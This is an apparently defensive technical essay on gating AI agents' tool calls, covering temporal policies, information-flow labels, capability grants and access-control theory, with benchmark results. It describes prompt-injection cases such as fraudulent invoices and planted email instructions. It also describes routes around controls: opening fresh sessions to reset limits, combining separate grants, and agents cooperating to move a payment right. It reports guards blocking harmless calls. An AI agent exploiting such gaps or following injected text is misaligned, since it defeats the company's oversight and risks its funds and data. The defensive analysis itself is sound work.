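| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 64% | 23% |
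| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MENTOR, prompt shield | 72% | 26% |

On Operations, Gemma 4 with the prompt shield did better than either commercial model without one. The standard errors are 5 to 7 points, so Haiku's gain on retail tasks could be due to chance. Gemma 4's retail result of 40 per cent with the prompt shield is also doubtful, because the same result is 25 or 26 per cent in the paper's other comparisons. The largest gains came on a separate benchmark of banking and healthcare procedures, where Llama 3.1, another small open model, failed every task at least once in five runs without a shield. With the prompt shield, it succeeded in all five runs on 76 per cent of the banking tasks and 85 per cent of the healthcare tasks.

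MENTOR didn't always score highest. With Qwen3.6, the largest open model in the tests, AgentSpec succeeded in 84 per cent of single runs on Operations and MENTOR's prompt shield in 79 per cent. Anand and colleagues say they didn't test Agent-C because its code was unavailable. Kamath and colleagues used different tasks and scoring, so nobody can rank MENTOR and Agent-C from the published figures.

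The failed runs support the case for guidance. On a business-class request like the one above, AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without telling the agent what to do instead, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard explains its refusals, but its explanations can be wrong. On one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row by Gemma 4, including harmless searches, on the grounds that the agent needed the user's confirmation, which the manual required only for certain actions. DynaGuard also sees only the calls that ran, so it can't detect that it is blocking the same call repeatedly.

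Progent, the remaining baseline, has a language model write rules during the task, and ordinary software then checks each call against them. These rules check only the arguments of the current call, so Progent relies on the model to account for earlier steps by rewriting the rules after each allowed call. On the Operations tasks, an agent must scan a piece of software before installing it, so the same installation call should change from forbidden to allowed after the scan. Across all the runs, Progent changed its verdict on a call in this way only once. It also took 34 seconds per call with Gemma 4, compared with less than a second for MENTOR's prompt shield.

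The prompt shield's advice doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to check the inventory before giving food to a patient with low magnesium. The prompt shield blocked the call to give food and named the inventory check, but the agent tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient. With the token shield, the agent couldn't generate the forbidden call, and it then checked the inventory and completed the treatment. However, the token shield depends on the exact format of a model's calls, so developers have to rebuild it for each new format.

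### Session history in a cloud service

Amazon offers ordering rules as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its cloud service for agents. According to the AWS documentation, *Temporal policies*, companies write these rules in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. Cedar rules can refer only to the current request, while Dogwood rules can also refer to earlier events. The gate allows a request only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so it refuses anything the rules don't mention.

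The documentation's example concerns an agent that sells shares. In the notation used above for payments, the rule is roughly:

`sell(r, s, n) → ONCE(≤ 1 h) approved(r, s, n)`

Here *r* is the resource the request acts on, *s* is the stock and *n* is the number of shares. Approval to sell 100 shares doesn't cover a sale of 200, or a sale of another stock. The rule also checks that the approval request returned "true", so a rejected request doesn't permit the sale.

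As with the ONCE version of the payment rule, the agent could use one approval several times within the hour. A company can prevent this with Dogwood's operator like SINCE, or with its operators that count events or add up amounts. A rule that adds up amounts could also cap the total that an agent pays out in a session, which no check on a single payment can do. AWS warns that when a condition refers to the action under review, the current request counts too, so a rule that allows one sale must accept a count of one, not zero. The payment rule needed PREV for the same reason.

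The service records a completed action as a "response" and a refused one as an "error", and a condition about responses does not apply to errors. Companies can run a rule in a log-only mode, which records its decisions without enforcing them. An accounts office could use this mode for a week to find out how many legitimate payments a new rule would block.

The history lasts for only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. A request without an identifier fails, but one with a new identifier starts an empty history. This is safe for a rule that requires approval, because the gate finds no approval and refuses the action. However, it resets the count for a rule that limits the number of payments. AWS acknowledges this problem for rate limits, and it affects any rule that forbids an action because of an earlier event. A company should therefore have its own software set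 the identifier and give the model no access to it.

When a company adds or updates a temporal policy, the service ends the active sessions, and the next request in each one fails. The agent must start a new session without the earlier history, so previous approvals no longer count.

No condition can refer to events more than 24 hours old, so an approval on Friday afternoon can't authorise a payment on Monday, and the service can't enforce a monthly limit for each supplier. Each policy can contain at most three temporal operators, and each policy engine can hold at most 25 temporal policies. These limits would accommodate a single payment procedure but not a manual with hundreds of history-dependent rules.

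The temporal rules don't cover requests between a gateway and an agent or tool that runs in a different AWS account or Region. If the finance department keeps its payment system in a separate account, the rules in the agent's account won't control requests to that system. When a request passes through software from outside AgentCore, the company must write code to make that software forward an identity token.

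### Conformance to the rules as written

When Agent-C reaches 100 per cent conformance, every call has satisfied the formulas that its developers wrote, but those formulas can differ from the company's policy. The shop's policy, for example, allows refunds to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues describe the condition they print as a faithful translation, but it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text `gift_card`. By itself, it would accept a card that doesn't exist or belongs to another customer. Even if the refund tool rejected such a card, the gate would count the call as conforming.

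The rule about customer confirmation has a similar gap. The policy requires an agent to get an explicit "yes" before it cancels an order. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the trace. The rule checks that the agent has called this tool with the right action and order number, but it doesn't check what the customer wrote, so an agent that called the tool without asking the customer would still conform. In accounts payable, the equivalent would be an agent that enters its own approvals in the log.

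Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy. With these rules, Qwen3-8B achieved the same 100 per cent conformance and 42.1 per cent utility as with the hand-written ones. They conclude that models can make such rules accessible to non-experts. But their hand-written rule lets the agent open a profile only if it belongs to the customer the agent has identified, while the model's version, at least as printed, requires only that the agent has identified somebody. The test was unlikely to expose this difference because it used ordinary tasks, in which customers don't ask for other people's profiles.

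The quality of the translation also affects how many tasks the agent completes. Anand and colleagues had several models translate the same manuals into rules for MENTOR, then tested the same Qwen3 agent on the same Operations tasks with each set of rules. The agent completed 64 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts when it used Claude Opus 5's rules, compared with 34 per cent when it used Qwen3.8's.

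Even a correct rule gives the wrong verdict if the gate has the wrong facts. MENTOR uses a separate language model, the labeller, to turn ordinary text into facts that a rule can use, such as turning a sentence about the distance to Chicago into "500 km or more". On 43 tasks about treating patients, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three attempts on 80 per cent of the tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. The rate was between 2 and 7 per cent with small open models that were not specially trained for labelling. Without a shield, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 33 per cent of these tasks, so using a shield with a poor labeller was much worse than using none.

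Benchmarks have the same weakness, since a scorer can detect only the errors its designers thought to check for. Anand and colleagues found that one benchmark for registering hospital patients ignored the arguments of the agent's calls. Of the runs by an unshielded Qwen3 agent that the benchmark scored as successful, 68 per cent contained a registration that contradicted the agent's earlier look-ups, for example on whether the patient's insurance was valid.

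MENTOR stores each formula with the manual sentence it came from, and the gate can display that sentence when it refuses a call. If the gate blocks a legitimate payment, the accounts staff can compare the sentence with what the gate did and correct the formula. A formula that is too lenient causes no refusal, so the staff would have to look for it by testing calls that the gate should block.

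## Withdrawing permissions after the agent has read certain data

Under the payment rule, an earlier step gives the agent a permission. An earlier step can also take one away. Suppose a personnel department gives an agent two tools: `read_payroll`, which fetches salaries, and `send_external`, which sends a message to someone outside the company. If the agent sends its message first and reads the payroll second, the message can't reveal any salaries from it. In the reverse order it can, either because the agent makes a mistake or because of a prompt injection. The company can keep both tools and forbid only the risky order:

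`send_external → ¬ONCE read_payroll`

The gate allows external messages until the agent reads the payroll and refuses them for the rest of the session.

This rule has two problems, both older than language models. It blocks harmless messages, so an agent that has read the payroll can't even confirm a lunch order with a caterer. It also misses some leaks. If the agent saves the salaries in a shared file, a second agent that has never called `read_payroll` can open the file and send them out.

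### Two older rules

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a code of practice for market analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside information about a competitor. Its rule groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. The system grants an analyst's request for a file if the analyst has already opened files from that company, or has opened nothing from the company's class.

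A new analyst can therefore open anything. Suppose she opens the files of Oil Company A and then those of Bank A, which is in a different class. The system will now refuse her access to Oil Company B. If she had started with Oil Company B, it would have refused her access to Oil Company A. A fixed list of clearances can't express a rule that depends on what she has already opened. If an analyst takes over from a sick colleague, her manager needs to know what she has already read, not only what she was allowed to read.

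Brewer and Nash also dealt with the shared-file problem. An analyst with access to Oil Company A and Bank A could copy the oil company's plans into the bank's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B might read them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash's second rule lets an analyst write to a company's files only if she can't read confidential files from any other company. An analyst who has opened two companies' files can therefore no longer write to either. The rule exempts only sanitised information, which is disguised to hide the company's identity, and Brewer and Nash assumed that the disguise works.

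Unlike the Chinese Wall, which prevents leaks of secrets, Biba's low-water-mark rule from the 1970s keeps out bad data. Every program and file has an integrity level, for example 0 for untrusted and 2 for critical. A program may read any file, but if the file's level is lower than its own, the program's level drops to match. It may change a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own.

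Applied to the accounts-payable agent, the rule works as follows:

| Step | Level of the data or system | Agent's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 |
| `look_up_supplier` | 2 | 2 |
| `read_inbox`, with a message from outside | 0 | 0 |
| `pay` | 2 | refused |

The manual of the operating system DragonFly BSD contrasts two approaches. Its strict Biba module stops a program from reading less trustworthy data, while its LOMAC module allows the read and lowers the program's trust level. Neither suits an agent whose job is to read invoices from strangers and pay them. The first would stop the agent from reading the invoices, and the second would stop it from paying anyone until somebody restarted it, because its level never rises again.

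### Labels that spread with the data

Newer systems label the data as well as the reader. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (the set of people who may read it). Anything derived from several pieces of data gets the most restrictive combination of their labels, so combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

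The gate checks the labels at each call. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. It allows a message only if every recipient is allowed to read all the data in it. Labels on files would let the gate stop the second agent in the payroll example, because the shared file would keep the payroll's label.

The weak point is the language model, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context influenced a given reply. The safe choice is therefore to give the reply the combined label of everything in the context. One untrusted email then makes every later call untrusted, as under the low-water-mark rule.

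FIDES avoids this by keeping the email out of the context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the context. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent fetches the emails into a variable and passes the variable to an isolated model with no tools. The isolated model writes the summary into a second variable, and the agent puts that variable's name in the message. A planted instruction could spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient, because the emails were never in the context of the model that chose the recipient.

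In some tasks, the main model's next step depends on the contents of the data. The model can open the variable, which taints its context, or get a restricted answer, such as yes or no, from the isolated model. FIDES can record the type of answer in the label, so a company could accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but not free text. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, though they did not test this feature. In the accounts office, the risk would also depend on the question, since an attacker could succeed just by getting a false "yes" when the agent asks whether an invoice is genuine.

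For the €4,800 invoice, the isolated model extracts the supplier's name from the email, and the agent passes it to `look_up_supplier`. In FIDES, a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so the account on file is labelled untrusted even though finance staff entered it. This makes sense because whoever wrote the email chose which supplier the agent looked up. But a gate that requires a trusted payee would then refuse every payment that starts with an email.

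CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, separates the main model from the data more fully. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls an isolated model whenever it needs to extract something from untrusted text. Every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks these against the company's policies before each tool call.

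The planning model can prepare branches in advance, but it can't revise the plan after seeing a result. This is manageable for short office tasks but harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents, and the resulting plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

When the plan is written first, software can check the order of actions before anything runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility makes such checks difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues respond with CaMeLoT, which translates the restricted program into a state machine and tests temporal rules on every path through it. If a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the incident team's approval, CaMeLoT returns the offending path to the planning model for repair.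 Because it approximates loops, it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values can only be checked when the plan runs.

### Security and utility in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They combined the benchmark's tasks with planted instructions from an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. Against a basic agent without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged. Against FIDES with its checks turned off, 21 succeeded. With checks on, none succeeded against any of the designs, including a basic agent that had labels but no variables.

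The figure of zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. Their formal guarantee also covers only direct flows of data. Suppose the agent reads the payroll and then decides whether to forward a public web page to an outsider. The page contains no salaries, so it may pass the confidentiality check, but the outsider could still learn something about the payroll from whether the page arrives.

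The cost in completed tasks was high, even without an attacker:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding label checks to the basic agent cut average task completion across the four settings from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES recovered only 8 points of the loss. In banking and Slack, more than 40 per cent of the tasks require the agent to read data before it can choose its next step. Many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is meant to block the resulting payments because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed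 68 per cent of travel tasks instead of 41, so better models should reduce failures of this kind.

FIDES also raises many false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares it with NeuroTaint, which tries to determine whether a source influenced an action. Of 140 test cases where the source had no influence, FIDES flagged 94 and NeuroTaint 1. Of 40 cases where untrusted data influenced the agent's choices indirectly, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint 3. NeuroTaint did worse on 14 harmless cases where several sources covered similar topics, flagging all of them while FIDES flagged 9. NeuroTaint's accuracy also depends on judging influence correctly, whereas FIDES assumes influence whenever data enters the context.

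### Meta's Rule of Two

Labelling every field is a lot of work. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a coarser rule that a developer can apply to a whole session. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A**: it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B**: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

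An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as human approval.

Meta's reasoning is that the worst attacks need all three properties. In its example, a spam email tells an email assistant to collect the contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads email only from trusted senders, if it has no access to private data, or if a person checks each draft before it is sent. The accounts-payable agent has all three properties because it reads email from strangers, opens a register of bank details and moves money. Under Meta's rule, it may keep all three only if a person supervises it.

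An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems (A and C), then gains that access and loses the ability to communicate (A and B). The switch goes only one way because the web text stays in the context. Meta mentions disabling only communication, but property C also includes changing state, so a company that followed the example literally might leave the agent able to edit the supplier register on instructions from a web page.

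Unlike the payroll rule, the Rule of Two lets an agent that reads no untrusted input open the payroll and then write to outsiders, since the agent has only B and C. Meta says that the Rule of Two doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, so a company that worries about accidental leaks also needs the payroll rule. Meta's post illustrates the Rule of Two with hypothetical agents and reports no tests.

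### How labels accumulate

Labels that can only become stricter eventually leave an agent with little it may do. Suppose an agent opens three documents. Ana, Ben and Carla may read the first, Ben, Carla and Dev may read the second, and Carla and Dev may read the third. Only Carla may read all three, so only she may read what the agent writes next. If the agent then opens a fourth document that only Ana and Ben may read, nobody may read what it writes after that. Integrity labels have the same problem. If one document in twenty is untrusted, an agent that opens 20 documents at random has only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, chance of keeping a trusted context.

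Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep to find out how much a company could reduce it by arranging its agents differently. They generated tasks of tool calls that depend on each other, marked some calls as sensitive and divided the calls among several agents. The simulation used no language model. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

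Agents that pass data directly to each other did best. When every message goes through a central coordinator, the coordinator picks up every label and passes it on. With 5 working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, this raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over direct links. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also helped, as did adding agents, since each has its own context. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every pair is connected, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

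No arrangement removed the problem. When one agent needs another's sensitive result, the result has to keep its label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that agents may otherwise become unusable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that estimate how much of the labelled data an output contains. An output with only a trace of the payroll could then pass, but so could one that reveals a single salary, since that is also a very small part of the payroll.

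### Releasing data by approval

A person can remove a label by judging that the data is safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds this into PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES. PRUDENTIA shows the agent which labels and policies apply, so that the agent can avoid opening untrusted variables unnecessarily. When the agent has to open one, it can ask the user to endorse the contents, which makes them trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the list once and let the agent carry out all ten, instead of approving ten separate calls.

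Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring how much protections limit an agent. Earlier tests compared protected agents, which got no human help, with unprotected ones that acted freely, although many companies would make an unprotected agent ask before every consequential action. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. On this measure, labels give the agent more freedom. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that must ask every time finished 24.3 per cent of tasks alone, compared with 35.5 per cent for a basic agent with labels, 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 59.1 per cent for PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across completed tasks), but finished slightly fewer tasks.

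These figures assume that the user never approves an attack. That assumption matters more for an endorsement than for a single approval. If the user overlooks a planted eleventh item in the to-do list, the agent will treat it as a trusted instruction and no later check will stop it. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users give a similarly general approval for releasing confidential data, because whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the situation. For the payroll, a person would approve a particular message to a particular recipient, and the salaries would otherwise stay confidential.

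### Starting a fresh session

The simplest way to restore a withdrawn permission is to restart the agent with an empty context. An agent that read the payroll in the morning can safely write to the caterer in the afternoon if it retains nothing from the morning. Software outside the model has to control the restart, as with Amazon's session identifiers, because otherwise the agent could escape a restriction by opening a new session.

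Brewer and Nash insisted that the record of past access be kept for each human user, not for each program the user runs, because otherwise an analyst could open two competitors' files by using two programs. If access were recorded separately for each agent session, an employee could do the same with two sessions and combine the results.

Many agents save notes for later sessions, which can undo the remedy even when nobody is trying to get round the rule. If the morning session notes that a colleague's salary will rise to €58,000, and the afternoon session loads that note, the afternoon's trace contains no call to `read_payroll`, so the gate allows the external message, and the agent may include the figure. Untrusted text can survive in the same way. An agent might save "the supplier has changed banks" from the fraudulent email, and a week later the note would look like the company's own knowledge.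 *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists both memory updates and privileged tool calls as things that untrusted data should not influence.

A company could stop the agent from saving notes once its context is tainted, but the agent would then forget much of what it learned from its work. The company could instead save each note with its label. This would be safe, but the old restrictions would return as soon as a new session loaded the note. Gregory and colleagues model persistent memory this way, with labels that never reset. If an agent loads all its notes at the start of each session, a single payroll note blocks external messages from the first step. To benefit from a fresh session, the company has to store restricted notes separately and load them only for tasks that need them.

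## Granting capabilities in stages

A fresh session can restore permissions that an agent has lost. Companies also give agents new permissions, sometimes for a few minutes within a task and sometimes for the rest of the deployment.

### Permissions that expire

A standing permission lasts until somebody withdraws it, while a just-in-time permission covers one task and ends when the task is done or a time limit is reached. Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays invoices in six batches a day, and each batch takes ten minutes. A standing permission lets the agent call `pay` 24 hours a day. Replacing it with six ten-minute grants limits that to one hour a day, which cuts the exposure time by about 96 per cent.

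The risk falls by the same proportion only if attacks come at random times. That might be roughly true of a thief who steals the agent's credentials and has to use them at once. Prompt injection isn't randomly timed, because a fraudulent invoice arrives as part of the work for which the agent needs `pay`. An instruction saved in the agent's notes can also stay there until the next grant. The payment rule therefore still has to restrict the payee and the amount during those ten minutes.

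A short time limit can also block legitimate work. If the limit starts when the agent requests approval, and staff take 15 minutes to answer, the permission expires before the agent can use it. The limit should start when the approval arrives.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system that sets each agent's permissions for its task. Before starting, the agent submits a manifest declaring the data it will read, the tools and network addresses it will use, and the actions that need a person's confirmation. The system then generates an interface that contains only these capabilities. If the manifest doesn't mention network access, the agent has no function for opening a connection. The system also ties each permission to the agent and the manifest, so the agent can't reuse it in another task. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests come from a trusted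 source. If an agent could write its own manifest after reading a malicious email, it might declare whatever the attacker wanted.

### Grants that combine

A deployment file specifies which program a company's servers should run and with what settings. Suppose an agent can edit this file, but only an engineer can start a deployment. Months later, the company lets the agent start deployments so it can restart a service at night. The agent can now change the live system that customers use, although the company never explicitly gave it permission to do so.

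The same could happen in the accounts office. An agent that may pay only the account on file can pay any account once somebody also lets it correct errors in the supplier register, because it can then change which account is on file. Zhao and colleagues call the deliberate use of such gaps a capability-composition attack. Each call in the attack complies with the policy for its own interface.

One broad grant can have the same effect as many narrow ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users write rules that allow it to run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, automatic mode does not apply any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.

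Expiry dates don't stop grants from combining. The agent might have permission to edit the deployment file for ten minutes at nine o'clock, and permission to start a deployment for ten minutes at two. It never holds both permissions at once, but its edit is still in the file at two o'clock. A list of current permissions would not reveal the problem, whereas an ordering rule can prevent it:

`start_deployment(f) → (¬edit(f) SINCE reviewed(f))`

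This rule allows a deployment only if somebody has reviewed file *f* and nobody has edited it since. It deals with one foreseen combination. A company would also like software to find unforeseen combinations, but software can do this only to a limited extent.

### Why no general test exists

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied how permissions spread when users and programs can pass them on. They recorded permissions in an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program that can act) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the matrix. For example, this one lets a file's owner share it:

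```
command CONFER_READ(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

Every command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object.

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't have it. Leaks are often harmless, since people share files on purpose. To look for harmful ones, a company would remove the people it trusts from the matrix and check whether the remaining subjects could leak the right through any sequence of commands. If they can't, the matrix is safe for that right.

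Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights over itself record the symbol on that square. The subject for the square where the machine is working also has a right for the machine's current state. Ownership links each subject to the next. For each move, a command replaces the old symbol and state with the new ones, and it creates another subject when the machine moves past the last square represented so far. The right for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so no algorithm can decide for every permission system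 whether a right can leak.

The question is undecidable even for some fixed sets of commands, so a company may not be able to design a test that works for its own system. Under the theorem, someone could still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues concluded that designers have to work with restricted or individual cases.

They identified two restricted cases. If every command performs a single operation, an algorithm can decide whether a right leaks. They wrongly assumed in their proof that the algorithm could ignore commands that delete rights, but Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* and confirmed the result. The restriction is severe, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

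The question is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, since the matrix then has a finite number of possible states. But even with only 5 subjects, 10 objects and 4 rights, the matrix has 200 yes-or-no entries and about 10⁶⁰ possible states. Harrison and colleagues proved that this case belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast.

### The take-grant model

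Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection operations can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments tend to miss. Their approach led to the take-grant model, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, presents as a response to the undecidability result. Instead of letting each system define its own commands, the model fixes four:

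- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over something can copy that thing's rights to itself.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over something can copy its own rights to that thing.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its rights over something.

With these rules, an algorithm can decide whether a subject could ever obtain a given right. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, notes that the algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the permission graph, even if subjects can create any number of new objects. When everything in the graph is a subject, a subject can obtain a right if another subject already has it and a chain of take or grant rights connects the two.

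Surprisingly, the direction of the links in the chain doesn't matter. Suppose a planning agent has the grant right over a payment agent, and only the payment agent can call `pay`. Permissions seem to flow only from the planner to the payer, but the two agents can reverse the flow:

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | The planner creates a credential store and has take and grant rights over it |
| 2 | The planner gives the payer the grant right over the store |
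| 3 | The payer copies its right to call `pay` into the store |
| 4 | The planner takes the right to call `pay` from the store |

The planner needs the payer's cooperation, which an attacker might obtain through prompt injection. Snyder shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act before a right can move. Here that number is two. A company could use it to estimate how many agents an attacker would need to control. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which a subject obtains a right without any original holder granting it. If the planner had the take right over the payer, it could steal the right to call `pay` without the payer doing anything.

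The take-grant model has no approvals or time limits, so it can overestimate what an agent could obtain. If the test finds no route to `pay`, adding an approval requirement can't create one. If the test finds a route, an approval rule might still block it, so the company needs a more detailed check.

On their own, these tests would miss the deployment problem, because the agent can change production without any right moving from one subject to another. In Harrison and colleagues' model, a designer could add a right called `change_production` and a command that gives it to any agent that can both edit the file and start a deployment. Software could then look for ways to obtain that right, but a person would first have to notice that the two permissions are dangerous together.

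For most companies, the simplest course is to prevent agents from passing on permissions or creating other agents with permissions of their own. Then only administrators can change the matrix, and they can review each new grant together with the agent's existing permissions and any files it has already changed. If agents need to delegate, a small, fixed set of rules is easier to analyse than a separate set for every tool.

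### Which capabilities to grant first

An agent with read access can show what it would do before it has permission to act. The accounts office could have the agent draft payments for a month while staff continue to pay invoices themselves, then compare the drafts with the actual payments. A mistake in a draft would waste some staff time but no money. Read access still carries some risk, as in the payroll example.

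Before the agent gets write access, the company should check that it can undo the agent's changes. If the agent will edit the supplier register, for example, staff can first restore last night's copy and time the restore. The agent should not be able to delete the backups, because deleting them could make its mistakes permanent.

A company often can't undo a payment, but it can limit the amount at risk. Uchibeke's example credential limits an agent to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day, and a company could raise these limits over time. His design also has assurance levels that rise with proof of identity, from a verified email address to bank statements. These levels help establish who is responsible for an agent, but they don't depend on whether the agent has been paying the right people.

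Besides deciding which tools an agent has, a company decides how closely people supervise their use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, which in the accounts office might look like this:

| Level | User's role | Example |
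|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Staff run the process and ask the agent for help, such as a summary of an invoice |
| 2 | Collaborator | Staff and the agent divide the invoices, and staff can take over any of the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the process and asks staff for advice, such as which invoices are urgent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts staff only when it is stuck or needs sign-off |
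| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and staff can only read the logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level independently of its capabilities. A highly capable agent can work at level 1, and a simple one that only performs calculations can run unsupervised. A company can therefore add a tool while keeping supervision tight, and relax it later. If the company changes both at once and something goes wrong, it will have more trouble finding the cause. The level can also differ by tool. The accounts-payable agent might read its inbox at level 5 but call `pay` only at level 4.

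The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular model, prompts, tools and environment, and changing any of these could invalidate it. If the company gave its agent a tool for editing the supplier register, the agent would need a new assessment, even with no history of mistakes.

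One proposed way to measure an agent's level is to give it tasks without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. However, an agent that can finish a task without help may still need supervision to do it safely. For example, it could pay every invoice without waiting for approval.

### How much a clean record proves

Individual users tend to give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. According to Anthropic data on Claude Code, reported by The Decoder in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent, so some experienced users may have replaced approval in advance with supervision during the work.

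The figures don't show whether the extra trust was justified. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product before they reached 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. By August, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

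Anthropic concluded from the February data that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. It cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That rate would be far too low for unsupervised payments.

An accounts office can estimate an upper bound on an agent's failure rate by counting its failures. If each run independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of handling 300 invoices without a mistake is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is just under 1 per cent, so after 300 clean runs the office can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At 10,000 payments a year, that still allows for almost 100 mistakes. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per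 cent would take about 3,000 clean runs.

The calculation depends on the runs being independent. If the 300 invoices were only 30 different cases, each repeated ten times, and the agent always handled identical cases the same way, the bound would be about 9.5 per cent.

It also depends on what the office counts as a failure. While staff approve every payment, a record with no wrong payments could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that staff caught them. If the company plans to remove the approval step, it should count every wrong payment the agent proposed, including those that staff refused.

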